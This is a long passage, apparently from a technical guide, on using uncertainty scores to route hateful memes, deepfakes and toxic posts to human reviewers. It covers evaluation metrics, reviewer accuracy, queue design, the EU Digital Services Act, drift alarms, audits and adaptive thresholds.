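Balancing the classes in a test set changes the mix of errors that deferral can catch. The classifier in the checklist for test sets catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 test posts are hateful, it misses 100 of them and raises 50 false alarms. If 5% are hateful, it misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. An uncertainty score that is good at finding missed hateful posts would do well on the first set but help little on the second, where most errors are false alarms. *A Novel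 Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy alone often fails with imbalanced classes and recommends metrics that allow other loss functions. An operator could assign a loss of 10 to a missed hateful post and 2 to a wrongful removal, as in the escalation rule.

Tuning a threshold on the test posts makes the result look too good. Gogulapati avoids this by fixing the candidate thresholds first, choosing among them on up to 1,000 separate images, and testing on another 10,000. The study reports three easily confused figures: the target risk, a statistical upper limit on risk computed before testing, and the risk observed in the test. With a target of 5%, the entropy score accepted 84.8% of test images, and the model was wrong on 2.05% of those.

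The upper limit had to correct for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With that correction, a threshold must accept at least 171 images without error to certify a risk of 5%. With only 250 images for choosing thresholds, the distance score couldn't meet the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tests thresholds for text models by averaging the gap between the target risk and the test risk over a range of targets. If thresholds set for 2%, 4% and 6% produce error rates of 3%, 4% and 8%, the average gap is 1 point.

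Many test sets have too few errors for a firm estimate. With 2,000 posts and a review capacity of 5%, only 100 posts go to review. If 40 of them are errors, review efficiency is 40%, with a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, so another uncertainty score with an efficiency of 45% may be no better. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 reviewed posts, drawn from 20,000. Only those 1,000 need labels, since review efficiency doesn't depend on the rest. Measuring selective risk requires a labelled sample of the automatic decisions.

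Coverage at a fixed risk is especially unstable. In the ten-post example, a 10% risk limit allows 70% coverage when the errors are at ranks 8, 9 and 10, but only 40% when the first error moves to rank 5. With a 15% limit, coverage is 80% in both cases. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that on a small dataset, a few answers can determine coverage at low risk limits.

Tied scores can also distort a curve. If all ten posts have the same confidence, the evaluator leaves them in file order, and the three errors happen to be last in the file, the AURC is 0.065, the best possible. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps tied answers in their input order when computing PRR. Gogulapati instead averages over random orders, which is safer for scores with many ties, such as agreement among ten sampled answers.

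Pooling scores from different versions of a model causes a related problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* trains on five splits of the data and fits a separate temperature for each, so a confidence of 0.90 can mean different things in different splits. The study therefore computes AURC separately for each split. A platform that refits its temperature should likewise compute AURC separately for the periods before and after the refit.

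### A minimum report

The results below should appear separately for familiar posts, for each kind of held-out novelty and for a random sample of live posts.

| Result | Details to give with it |
|---|---|
| Test data | Source and dates, whether posts contain images, text or both, share of hateful posts, number of independent groups, what was held out |
| Model accuracy | Number of errors, split into missed hateful posts and false alarms |
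| AUROC for errors | 95% interval from resampling whole groups, treatment of ties, result for the largest class probability |
| Calibration error and a proper score | Number and type of bins, data used for the temperature |
| Review efficiency and system accuracy at the real review capacity | Result of random selection, assumed accuracy of reviewers |
| Selective risk at the matching coverage | Data used to set the threshold, target risk if there was one |
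| AUGRC, plus AURC for comparison with older work | Formula, and whether scores were pooled across models |
| OOD AUROC and FPR95, if the system uses a familiarity score | The two groups compared, share of unfamiliar posts that the model gets wrong |

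## Organising the human review

The calculations so far assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they are right about a share $h$ of the escalated posts. The model alone would have been right about 1 minus the review efficiency, so replacing its verdicts with the reviewers' changes system accuracy by

$$\text{gain} = \text{review capacity} \times (\text{review efficiency} - 1 + h).$$

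In the running example, with a review efficiency of 40% and reviewers who are right 80% of the time, review raises system accuracy by 5% × 0.2, or 1 percentage point, to 93%. Perfect reviewers would raise it to 94%. If the reviewers are equally accurate on all 500 posts, they correct 160 of the model's 200 errors but also overturn 60 of its 300 correct verdicts.

| Reviewers right on | System accuracy at 10% efficiency | At 20% | At 40% |
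|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| 90% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 90.5% | 91.0% | 92.0% |

The model is right on 92% of posts without review, so reviewers who are right 80% of the time make the results worse whenever efficiency is below 20%.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) provides real numbers for the formula. A Google DeepMind model and people recruited online checked whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The model was right on 87.7% of them. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on 60.5%, and a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. The formula predicts a gain of 14.6% × (0.395 − 1 + 0.713), or 1.6 points, and accuracy rose by that amount, to 89.3%.

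High review efficiency doesn't guarantee that human review will improve accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with over 420 people on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, it was wrong 62.3% of the time, which would be a high review efficiency. But unaided people answered only 28.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the model, so handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy.

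An operator therefore has to measure $h$ on escalated posts. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote was right on 80.6% of all sentences, 9 points more than on those that were difficult for the model. The operator can measure $h$ by mixing posts with known answers into the queue. Adding 25 a day gives 500 answers in 20 days, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 3.5 points. These posts need to be as difficult as those the system normally escalates.

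### How well people detect deepfakes

*DF26* (2026) tested how well people recognise fakes from seven recent video generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. An estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, judged silent five-second clips, half of them fake. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. Their accuracy on real clips stayed between 73% and 76%.

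If half of the escalated clips were fake, the figures for the new generators would give an $h$ of 64%, and review would help only at an efficiency above 36%. Platform reviewers should do better, since they can listen to the sound, look at the account and search for the original. But they can't be expected to catch everything the model misses. Nine detectors trained on older fakes had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.70 on the same new material.

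People did better in two other studies:

- In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people each watched four videos of public figures with sound. They were right on 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos.
- In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each, some of them real and some partly altered. They were right 75.3% of the time, more often than any automated method in the comparison.

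In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, viewers' confidence did not indicate which videos were harder, averaging 3.56 out of 5 on deepfakes and 3.57 on real videos. In about 80% of deepfake judgments, people reported using visual clues, sound and background knowledge together, but these judgments were no more accurate than those based on fewer kinds of evidence. The study also reports worse calibration on deepfakes, with an expected calibration error of 32% against 24% on real videos. But those figures average errors computed from only two videos per person. The study's figures for individual judgments are nearly equal, at 14% for deepfakes and 13% for real videos.

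Training can help people spot generated faces if it matches the generator that made them. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assigned 524 people to one of five image generators and tested them on real and fake faces. Half of the training groups watched a five-minute video about flaws in generated faces. The others watched a one- to three-minute video about their assigned generator. Both kinds of training included practice questions with explanations.

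| Accuracy on single faces, before → after | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

The newest generators were not the hardest to detect, because untrained people could notice that many of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces looked too perfect.

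The experiment had no untrained group, and participants saw different images before and after training, so practice or easier images may explain part of the gains. Comparing the two kinds of training gives better evidence, and it supports a short lesson on each important new generator. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

Seeing a real face next to the fake also raised accuracy for four of the five generators, but participants knew that exactly one of the two was real. Reviewers rarely have such a comparison unless they can find the original of an altered picture. Feedback on individual cases is not a complete remedy either. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found that people still often made wrong and overconfident judgments after receiving corrections on audiovisual deepfakes.

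### Agreement on hateful memes

Unlike whether a video is fake, whether a meme is hateful depends on a definition, so researchers measure how often people agree. When two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes in FBHM, their Cohen's kappa was 0.84. Since two thirds of the memes were hateful, this corresponds to agreement on about 93% of them. Bhaskar and colleagues had chosen the templates to illustrate particular techniques and written a 40-page guide to them, so reviewers working through a live queue will probably agree less often.

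A reviewer's confidence may show which meme labels are doubtful. A language-technology researcher checked the labels of 200 FBHM memes and rated their confidence in each judgment. They were highly confident about 189 memes and agreed with 98.4% of those labels, but they agreed with only 2 of the other 11. Asking reviewers how sure they are and sending the doubtful cases to a colleague takes little effort.

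The evidence for this is thin, however, because it comes from one person and 11 uncertain cases. The researcher could also call a label "borderline", which counted as not agreeing with it. This happened for 8 of the 12 memes without agreement, so the confidence rating and the label check partly measured the same hesitation.

The same researcher rated 38 memes as hard to judge, and these included 33 of the model's 100 errors but only 5 of its 100 correct predictions. A queue that captures many of the model's errors will therefore tend to contain memes that people also find hard.

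### Human disagreement and costly errors

The posts people disagree about may not be the ones where an automatic decision does the most damage. Yadav (2026) tested this in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, using 142,658 online comments without images. The dataset records what share of raters called each comment toxic. A cheap commercial model answered ten yes-or-no questions about every comment, including whether it was toxic and whether it showed any of six specific features, such as threats or insults.

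Yadav tested how well two uncertainty scores picked out the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. The ordinary confidence score, based on how close the model's probability of "toxic" was to 50%, had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The other score was the average entropy of the model's answers about the six features, which is high when several of those answers are uncertain. It had an AUROC of 0.75.

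The ranking reversed when the aim was to reduce losses. Yadav assigned a loss of 5 to leaving a toxic comment up, 1 to removing a harmless one and 0.5 to a review, and used the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was. Selecting comments for review by ordinary confidence gave a loss of 0.504, averaged over all levels of coverage, compared with 0.542 for the six-question score and 0.546 for random selection. The best possible selection would have given 0.417.

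The aims conflict because the comments that raters disagree about most may not be the ones most worth reviewing. If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so review doesn't reduce the loss. If one sixth of the raters call it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected loss of 0.83, so review reduces the loss by 0.33.

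Ordinary confidence did well partly by luck. The model called too many comments toxic, so when it gave a comment a 50% probability of being toxic, only about 24% of raters agreed that it was. That is close to one-sixth, the point where review reduces loss most. After recalibration, choosing the comments closest to 50% gave a loss of 0.554, which is worse than choosing at random. Ranking by expected loss, as in the section on escalation, gave a loss of 0.505 and doesn't depend on that coincidence.

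On a second dataset, of hate speech from another platform, the six-question score had an AUROC for disagreement of only 0.52. Perspective is a specialist toxicity classifier trained on the original dataset. On 435 comments from that dataset, its ordinary confidence tracked disagreement better than its version of the six-question score did (0.75 against 0.68). An operator should test any such score against votes from its own reviewers.

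### Separate queues

Yadav's results suggest using expected loss to decide whether to review a post, and the reason for the uncertainty to decide who reviews it.

| Reason for uncertainty | Possible signals | Where the post goes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence, such as whether a picture is genuine | Unfamiliar image, detectors that disagree, a model answer of "unclear" | A forensic check of the original file, earlier copies and the source |
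| Unclear policy | Reviewers who cite different rules for similar posts | Policy staff, who write a ruling for all such posts |
| Contested meaning | Split votes on similar posts, uncertain answers to sub-questions | Several reviewers |
| None of these | High expected loss alone | One reviewer |

A generative model can help sort posts into queues if its prompt allows one answer for inconclusive evidence and another for an inconclusive definition, as in the test by Bachar and colleagues. Yadav did not test such queues with real reviewers, so an operator should first try them on a small share of posts.

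More votes can't replace missing evidence. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of recognising a convincing fake, a majority of three independent reviewers recognises it only 35% of the time. One person who finds the original photo can settle the case. Policy questions also call for a ruling rather than votes. If 40 posts use the same new template that the rules don't cover, one ruling can decide them all, while separate reviews may produce inconsistent decisions.

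For contested posts, the majority verdict of three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would be right 90% of the time. Real reviewers gain less because they tend to find the same cases difficult. In the study by Jain and colleagues, combining an average of 5.5 judgments per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, whereas five independent judgments would have given about 90%.

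Extra votes also use up capacity. If a third reviewer votes only when the first two disagree, each post takes 2.3 reviews on average, so 500 reviews cover about 215 posts. At 40% efficiency and 90% accuracy, the system gains about 64 correct decisions, compared with 100 when single reviewers judge 500 posts. Panels are therefore best kept for posts where a single reviewer is barely better than the model, or where consistency matters in itself.

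The choice of panel members affects the verdict. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of 11 text models with hate speech labels from white and non-white men and women. Some models predicted the labels of minority annotators accurately but with low confidence. A panel drawn from one group could therefore reach a verdict on a contested post that people in the targeted group would reject. Recording individual votes makes such patterns visible.

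### Showing or hiding the model's verdict

Reviewers can work faster if they see the model's conclusions, but they may also copy its mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the model's output, such as search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. People given this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the model's verdict, which they did not see, was right, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time and the unaided group 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups that also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the model was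 right, but did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with its confidence score had the same drawback, even without the reasoning.

These groups gave too few judgments per sentence for majority voting to help, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people. Using their majority votes for the 280 sentences raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But by a later round, the pool of participants had more practice, and individual unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than working alone. An operator should therefore repeat such a test as reviewers gain experience.

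Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy on low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, although people did no worse on the model's errors than without help. Either way, reviewers who mostly adopt the model's correct answers add little to a system that already has them.

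Both studies used text, and neither involved professional moderators. For memes, a sensible starting point is to show reviewers the post, its context, the relevant rule and any factual evidence, such as the meaning of an obscure symbol, but not the model's verdict. *ComplLLM* (2026) offers an intermediate option for toxic conversations, in which reviewers see a short description, such as "promotes violence", with an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation.

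If reviewers do need the verdict, the system can ask for their own judgment before showing it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. The operator can also use these independent judgments to measure the model's errors.

### Time, exposure and posts that wait

Escalated posts may take longer to judge than average ones. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided people checked about 25 sentences an hour from the full set. In the second, which used only the 611 sentences with lower model confidence, people checked about 14 an hour. Most of the second group also had model output to read, so difficulty isn't the only explanation. If a platform's reviewers slowed down this much, a team with time for 500 average posts could judge only about 280 escalated ones. Operators should measure review capacity in hours as well as posts.

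Review also exposes people to harmful material. Bhaskar and colleagues warned their annotators about the content, let them stop at any time and encouraged frequent breaks. A platform can also blur images until the reviewer chooses to view them, and limit how long anyone spends on the worst queues. Panels increase exposure, because three people reviewing each of 500 posts makes 1,500 viewings. Automatically removing clear violations reduces exposure, which is another advantage of choosing posts for review by uncertainty instead of toxicity.

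The system must also decide whether a post stays visible while it waits. Under the losses from the section on escalation, leaving the post up is better when its probability of being hateful is below 1/6. A post at 0.12 would stay up, and a post at 0.40 would be hidden. This assumes that the harm from showing a hateful post and the harm from hiding a harmless one build up at the same pace. If most people see a post in its first few hours, a hateful post left up does most of its damage before a slow review can remove it. A platform can also keep a post available but stop recommending it.

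### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to make or check every moderation decision. Its main requirements for automated moderation apply at three points.

| Stage | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| When a platform removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its rules (Article 17) | A statement of reasons that tells the user about any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision |
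| When a user complains (Article 20) | Free access to a complaints system for at least six months, and decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means |
| In public reports, at least once a year (Article 15) | The number of complaints, the median time to decide them, the number of reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |

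People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaints and reporting duties. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. They must also say how many moderators they have and describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. A platform that hides or demotes a suspicious post before it is reviewed should expect to explain that decision as well.

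The Act gives no formula for the error rate, and complaints are a poor way to estimate it. For example, a platform might automatically remove 300 posts, 60 of them wrongly. If 20 of the affected users complain and 15 succeed, the platform has reversed 75% of the contested decisions but only 5% of its removals, while the true error rate among removals is 20%. None of these figures includes hateful posts that the system left up.

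A better method is to have people review a random sample of all automatic decisions, but their mistakes distort the measured error rate. Suppose the model is wrong on 6.3% of these decisions, as in the running example at 40% efficiency, and reviewers are right 95% of the time. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will disagree with it on 0.063 × 0.95 + 0.937 × 0.05, or 10.7%, of the sample. An operator who knows the reviewers' accuracy can recover the model's true error rate as (10.7% − 5%)/0.9 = 6.3%. This correction fails if reviewers and the model tend to miss the same hateful posts, because reviewers then mark the model's errors as correct.

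## Keeping the system valid as content changes

A threshold that works at launch can stop working within months. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a text classifier for Stack Exchange questions over 52 weeks. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining every quarter kept it much steadier. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites evidence of a similar decline in detectors trained on pre-2023 data and tested on fakes from 2024 and 2025.

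### Why a threshold goes out of date

- **New content.** The model meets formats it has not learned, and its confidence stops matching its accuracy.
- **A different share of hateful posts.** If the share rises from 2% to 6%, a post with a 25% probability of being hateful should now have a probability of 51%, by the odds formula in the section on calibration.
- **A new policy.** The posts stay the same but the right labels change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, report that TikTok often updates its labelling guidelines monthly.
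- **An updated model.** The same post gets a different score. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier, varied significantly between evaluation periods.

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, measured how new content affects calibration, using an image-only face detector and 21 generators. Biswas fitted one calibrator on familiar generators and left it unchanged. Its calibration error averaged 3.3% on generators where the detector's AUROC was above 0.85, but 45.1% where the AUROC was below 0.60. A generator's release year had no significant effect once Biswas accounted for how well the detector performed on it. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule can therefore come too late for a generator on which the detector performs poorly.

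### Errors that reviewers never see

If only escalated posts get human labels, the operator never learns about the model's confident mistakes, which is known as the selective-labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes this problem for child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only for cases a person screens in. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the affected fields.

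In the running example, a review efficiency of 40% leaves 600 errors among the 9,500 automatic decisions. Suppose people start posting a new hate symbol 100 times a day, and the model classifies every one of these posts as harmless with a confidence of 0.98. Automatic errors rise from 600 in 9,500 (6.3%) to 700 in 9,600 (7.3%). Reviewers' records don't change, because they still receive the same 500 posts and overturn the same 200 verdicts.

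Recalibrating only on escalated posts can make the model's confidence less accurate on other posts. Suppose the escalated posts have a confidence of 0.60 and the model is right on 55% of them. A temperature of 2 corrects this, but it also lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.88, even if the model is right on 98% of those posts. Conversely, if the model is well calibrated on the escalated posts, the fitted temperature stays at 1, no matter how many of its confident predictions on other posts are wrong.

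User reports reveal some of the model's confident mistakes. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes reviewers who label posts from both the enforcement system and user reports, and these labels then train the models. But reports cover only posts that someone saw and chose to report.

### Auditing automatic decisions

The remedy is to have reviewers check a random sample of automatic decisions, whatever the model's confidence. If they find 30 errors in 1,000 audited posts, the estimated error rate is 3%, and the 95% margin is

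$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1 point either way.

A platform with 500 reviews a day could use 50 of them to audit random automatic decisions, reaching 1,000 audited decisions in 20 days. Fifty escalated posts would contain about 20 errors, while 50 random automatic decisions would contain about 3, so the audit would result in roughly 17 fewer errors corrected each day. The actual reduction should be smaller, because the audit would displace the least uncertain of the escalated posts.

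If one audit of this size finds 3% and the next finds 4%, the difference could be chance, though a rise to 5% probably isn't. A format that makes up 1% of automatic decisions contributes only about 10 posts to the audit. Reviewers' mistakes also distort the measured rate, as explained in the previous section, so audited posts should get more careful labels than ordinary ones.

The audit also provides the missing labels for recalibration, as long as each post is weighted by the number of posts it represents. If 450 posts are escalated and 50 of the other 9,550 are audited, each escalated post has a weight of 1 and each audited post has a weight of 191.

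Chen and colleagues describe a similar check at TikTok, in a system that labels videos to train other models and to measure how common violations are. The system accepts the model's confident labels, and people label the other videos. TikTok checks the quality of a sample of the accepted labels, using the same sampling rate as for human labels.

Outsiders can audit a platform whose posts are public. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and a random sample of all posts. Annotators agreed with 90.3% of the automated labels and 75.5% of the manual ones, though the two types of label cover different kinds of harm. Only the random sample could reveal harmful posts that Bluesky had missed.

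### What each alarm can detect

| Signal | Labels needed | What a change can mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | None | New content, a different share of hate or an updated model | Confident errors |
| Distance from older posts | None | New topics or formats | Whether the model gets them wrong |
| Escalation rate | None | More posts below the threshold | Confident errors; any change at all if the platform escalates a fixed number |
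| Overturn rate, the share of escalated verdicts that reviewers reverse | Escalated posts | A worse model, a better error ranking, or a change in reviewers or policy | Errors among automatic decisions |
| Audited error rate | Random automatic decisions | A real change in automatic errors | Small changes and rare formats |

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several drift alarms on text. When they moved a classifier from older online comments to newer ones, the share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points. The average entropy of the classifier's predictions rose by less than 0.01 bits, the average toxicity score barely changed, and a measure of overall change in wording stayed far below its alarm level. The only alarms that fired used labels of missed toxic comments or of attacks on identity groups. With a much larger shift, to hate speech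 that people had written to fool classifiers, missed toxic comments rose by 13 percentage points and entropy rose by 0.22 bits, enough to trigger the entropy alarm. The wording measure still stayed just below its alarm level.

Biswas had better results with entropy. For the main detector, average entropy separated generators with high calibration error from the rest with an AUROC of 0.99. But each average covered images from a single generator, and a platform receives a mixture in which a new generator may be rare. Measures of how far the scores had moved from a reference set were unreliable. One such measure correlated positively with detection AUROC for one detector (0.96) and negatively for two others (−0.34 and −0.94). An alarm tuned on one detector could therefore flag the wrong generators on another.

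Alarms also need a sensible limit. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) sets the initial limit at the 95th percentile and recommends adjusting it to the application. If the platform in the running example used that limit for individual posts, the 5% of familiar posts above it would fill the review queue.

The overturn rate is hard to interpret because reviewers change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates tweet reviewers whose accuracy crosses the classifier's over time, which changes whether a reviewer or the classifier is the better choice. The known-answer posts used to measure reviewers' accuracy can also show whether the reviewers or the model changed.

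### Recalibrating and moving the threshold

The operator should try the cheapest repair first: recalibrate, then move the threshold, then add examples, and retrain only if these fail.

Biswas found that recalibrating on about 100 labelled images from a new generator brought the typical calibration error down to 3–5%, even where the detector had been close to guessing. In those cases, though, the detector still could not tell the generator's fakes from real images, so the corrected scores are nearly the same for every image and can't be used to choose which ones to review.

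If calibration is sound but the audited error rate is above the operator's limit, the next step is to send more posts to human review. This works only if reviewers have time for them. After a policy change, the operator should first relabel the calibration posts under the new rules. Before a model update, it helps to score the same recent posts with the old and new versions and choose the new threshold.

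### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal methods move the threshold automatically. As in the section on escalation, the system gives each post a set of possible labels and escalates the post if the set contains both. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the permitted error level after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

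Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set left out the right label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, which makes later sets larger and sends more posts to review. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 successes to reverse the effect of one error.

After $T$ posts, the average error rate is guaranteed to be within $(\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma)/(T\gamma)$ of the target, however the content changes. With $\alpha_1$ = 5%, this bound is 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 posts. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a single week can still have many errors. Like conformal risk control, the method doesn't limit the number of reviews. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends it to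 shifts whose size is unknown and changes over time.

This update requires the correct label for every post, including those decided automatically, so a deferral system can't use it directly. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) instead uses labels from random queries, much like a random audit. For each queried post, the algorithm calculates how every candidate threshold would have performed, then gives more weight to those that did well.

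The price is a weaker guarantee. With $M$ candidate thresholds, the expected share of posts that get a set containing the right label is at least

$$\beta - \frac{2\sqrt{\ln M} + 1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where the operator chooses $\beta$. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 posts, the method queries 4.6% of posts and the guarantee is 22 points below $\beta$. With a million posts, or 100 days on the example platform, it queries 1% and the gap is 4.7 points. In a test on text prompts with 14 safety labels, the method queried about 5% of prompts. Its label sets were only somewhat larger than those of Gibbs and Candès' method, which saw every label.

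*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also manipulate confidence scores. Results on ordinary data therefore do not establish that the system is safe against attackers.

### Adding examples without retraining

An operator can add a new meme format to a retrieval-based classifier by storing labelled examples of it, without changing the model's weights. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, trained a small network on top of a frozen CLIP-based encoder. Training pulls each meme's vector towards those of similar memes with the same label and pushes it away from those of similar memes with the opposite label, which are often benign confounders. To classify a new meme, the system finds its nearest labelled neighbours,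 adds up the similarities of the hateful ones, subtracts those of the harmless ones, and converts the total into a probability.

When trained on memes about COVID-19 and tested on the Hateful Memes dataset, the system had an AUROC of 0.60 with the COVID-19 memes as its database and 0.67 with the Hateful Memes training set instead. Training on Hateful Memes as well raised the AUROC to 0.87, so replacing the database without retraining closed about a quarter of the gap between 0.60 and 0.87.

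The 2025 version by Mei and colleagues uses a generative VLM and does much better. In the same test, it scored 0.77 with retrieval and 0.60 with its trained classification head. In the opposite direction, from Hateful Memes to COVID-19 memes, it scored 0.89 and 0.58. But the retrieval database held the new collection's whole training set, and an operator facing a new format may have only a few examples. This is also the system that lost 11 to 14 points on 2025 Twitter memes when its examples were a quarter old.

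Accuracy levelled off at about 20 neighbours, but using that many creates a problem for rare formats. Suppose a hateful meme in a new format has five hateful neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 and 15 harmless ones with a similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the harmless total from the hateful total gives 4.5 − 9 = −4.5, so the probability of "hateful" is only 1%. With 12 hateful neighbours and 8 harmless ones at the same similarities, it is 99.8%. These probabilities are extreme because the formula sums similarities instead of averaging them, so they need calibration before they can guide escalation.

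Examples can also go into a generative model's prompt. Chen and colleagues gave their model up to 96 expert-chosen examples of sexually suggestive videos, and accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. With too many examples, performance levelled off or fell. Mei and colleagues found that examples in the prompt helped little with memes, so this approach needs testing on the platform's own posts.

### Retraining on chosen examples

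When new examples are not enough, the operator has to update the model itself. Xin and colleagues compared two ways to choose 800 recent comments for a light update. One was a random sample balanced between toxic and harmless comments. The other favoured toxic comments the model missed, harmless ones it flagged, and uncertain cases.

On the newer comments, the original model caught 84.5% of toxic comments, the random update 85.0% and the targeted update 87.8%. The paper also reports that the random update left the smallest share of comments both toxic and missed, at 5.0%. That figure doesn't fit the others, because half of the test comments appear to be toxic, and catching 85.0% of them would leave 7.5% of all test comments toxic and missed.

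After the targeted update, the model caught 85% of the hate speech written to fool classifiers, up from 71%. The reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 71% of harmless comments, up from 63%. Some of the gain therefore came from flagging more comments overall, which a lower threshold for "toxic" could also have done.

The targeted update included 280 toxic comments chosen because the model was likely to miss them. On a live platform, audits are the main way to find toxic posts that the model confidently misses. If 3% of automatic decisions are wrong, auditors would have to check about 9,300 posts to find 280 errors, so most of the examples have to come from targeted searches and user reports.

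### When a new format floods the queue

A change in how people write can overload reviewers even if the meaning stays the same. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) set a text classifier's thresholds on English posts and then tested it on the same posts rewritten in a mix of Tamil and English. The share sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. Wrongly flagged harmless posts rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, while hateful posts that the system let through fell from 4.0% to 1.1%.

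Suppose 1,000 of the example platform's 10,000 daily posts suddenly use one new template. The model gives them all a confidence between 0.60 and 0.70 and is right on 60% of them. The other 9,000 posts still match the reliability table in the section on calibration, so 450 of them also fall below the threshold of 0.70. This puts 1,450 posts a day in the review queue, but reviewers can check only 500.

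The operator could lower the confidence threshold until only 500 posts fall below it and go to review. Alternatively, software could group near-copies so that one decision covers a whole group. The table is based on the assumption that there are 50 groups of 20 posts and that every post in a group has the same correct label.

| | Higher bar for review | One decision per group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews spent on the new template | about 250 | 50 |
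| Reviews spent on other posts | about 250 | 450 |
| Errors corrected | 209 | 589 |
| Errors left | 911 | 531 |

These numbers understate the risk of grouping, because near-copies can have opposite labels, as the skunk and rose memes do. If 10% of the posts in each group should get the opposite verdict, the net number of corrected errors falls from 589 to 489. Grouping loses its advantage when that share reaches 38%.

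Posts in a group should therefore match in both picture and caption, and reviewers should check several posts from each group. Checking three posts per group takes 150 reviews instead of 50, and the extra 100 reviews could have corrected about 40 errors elsewhere. If the three verdicts differ, the group should be split. A reviewer's mistake about a group of 20 also affects all 20 posts instead of one, which justifies a second opinion on large groups.
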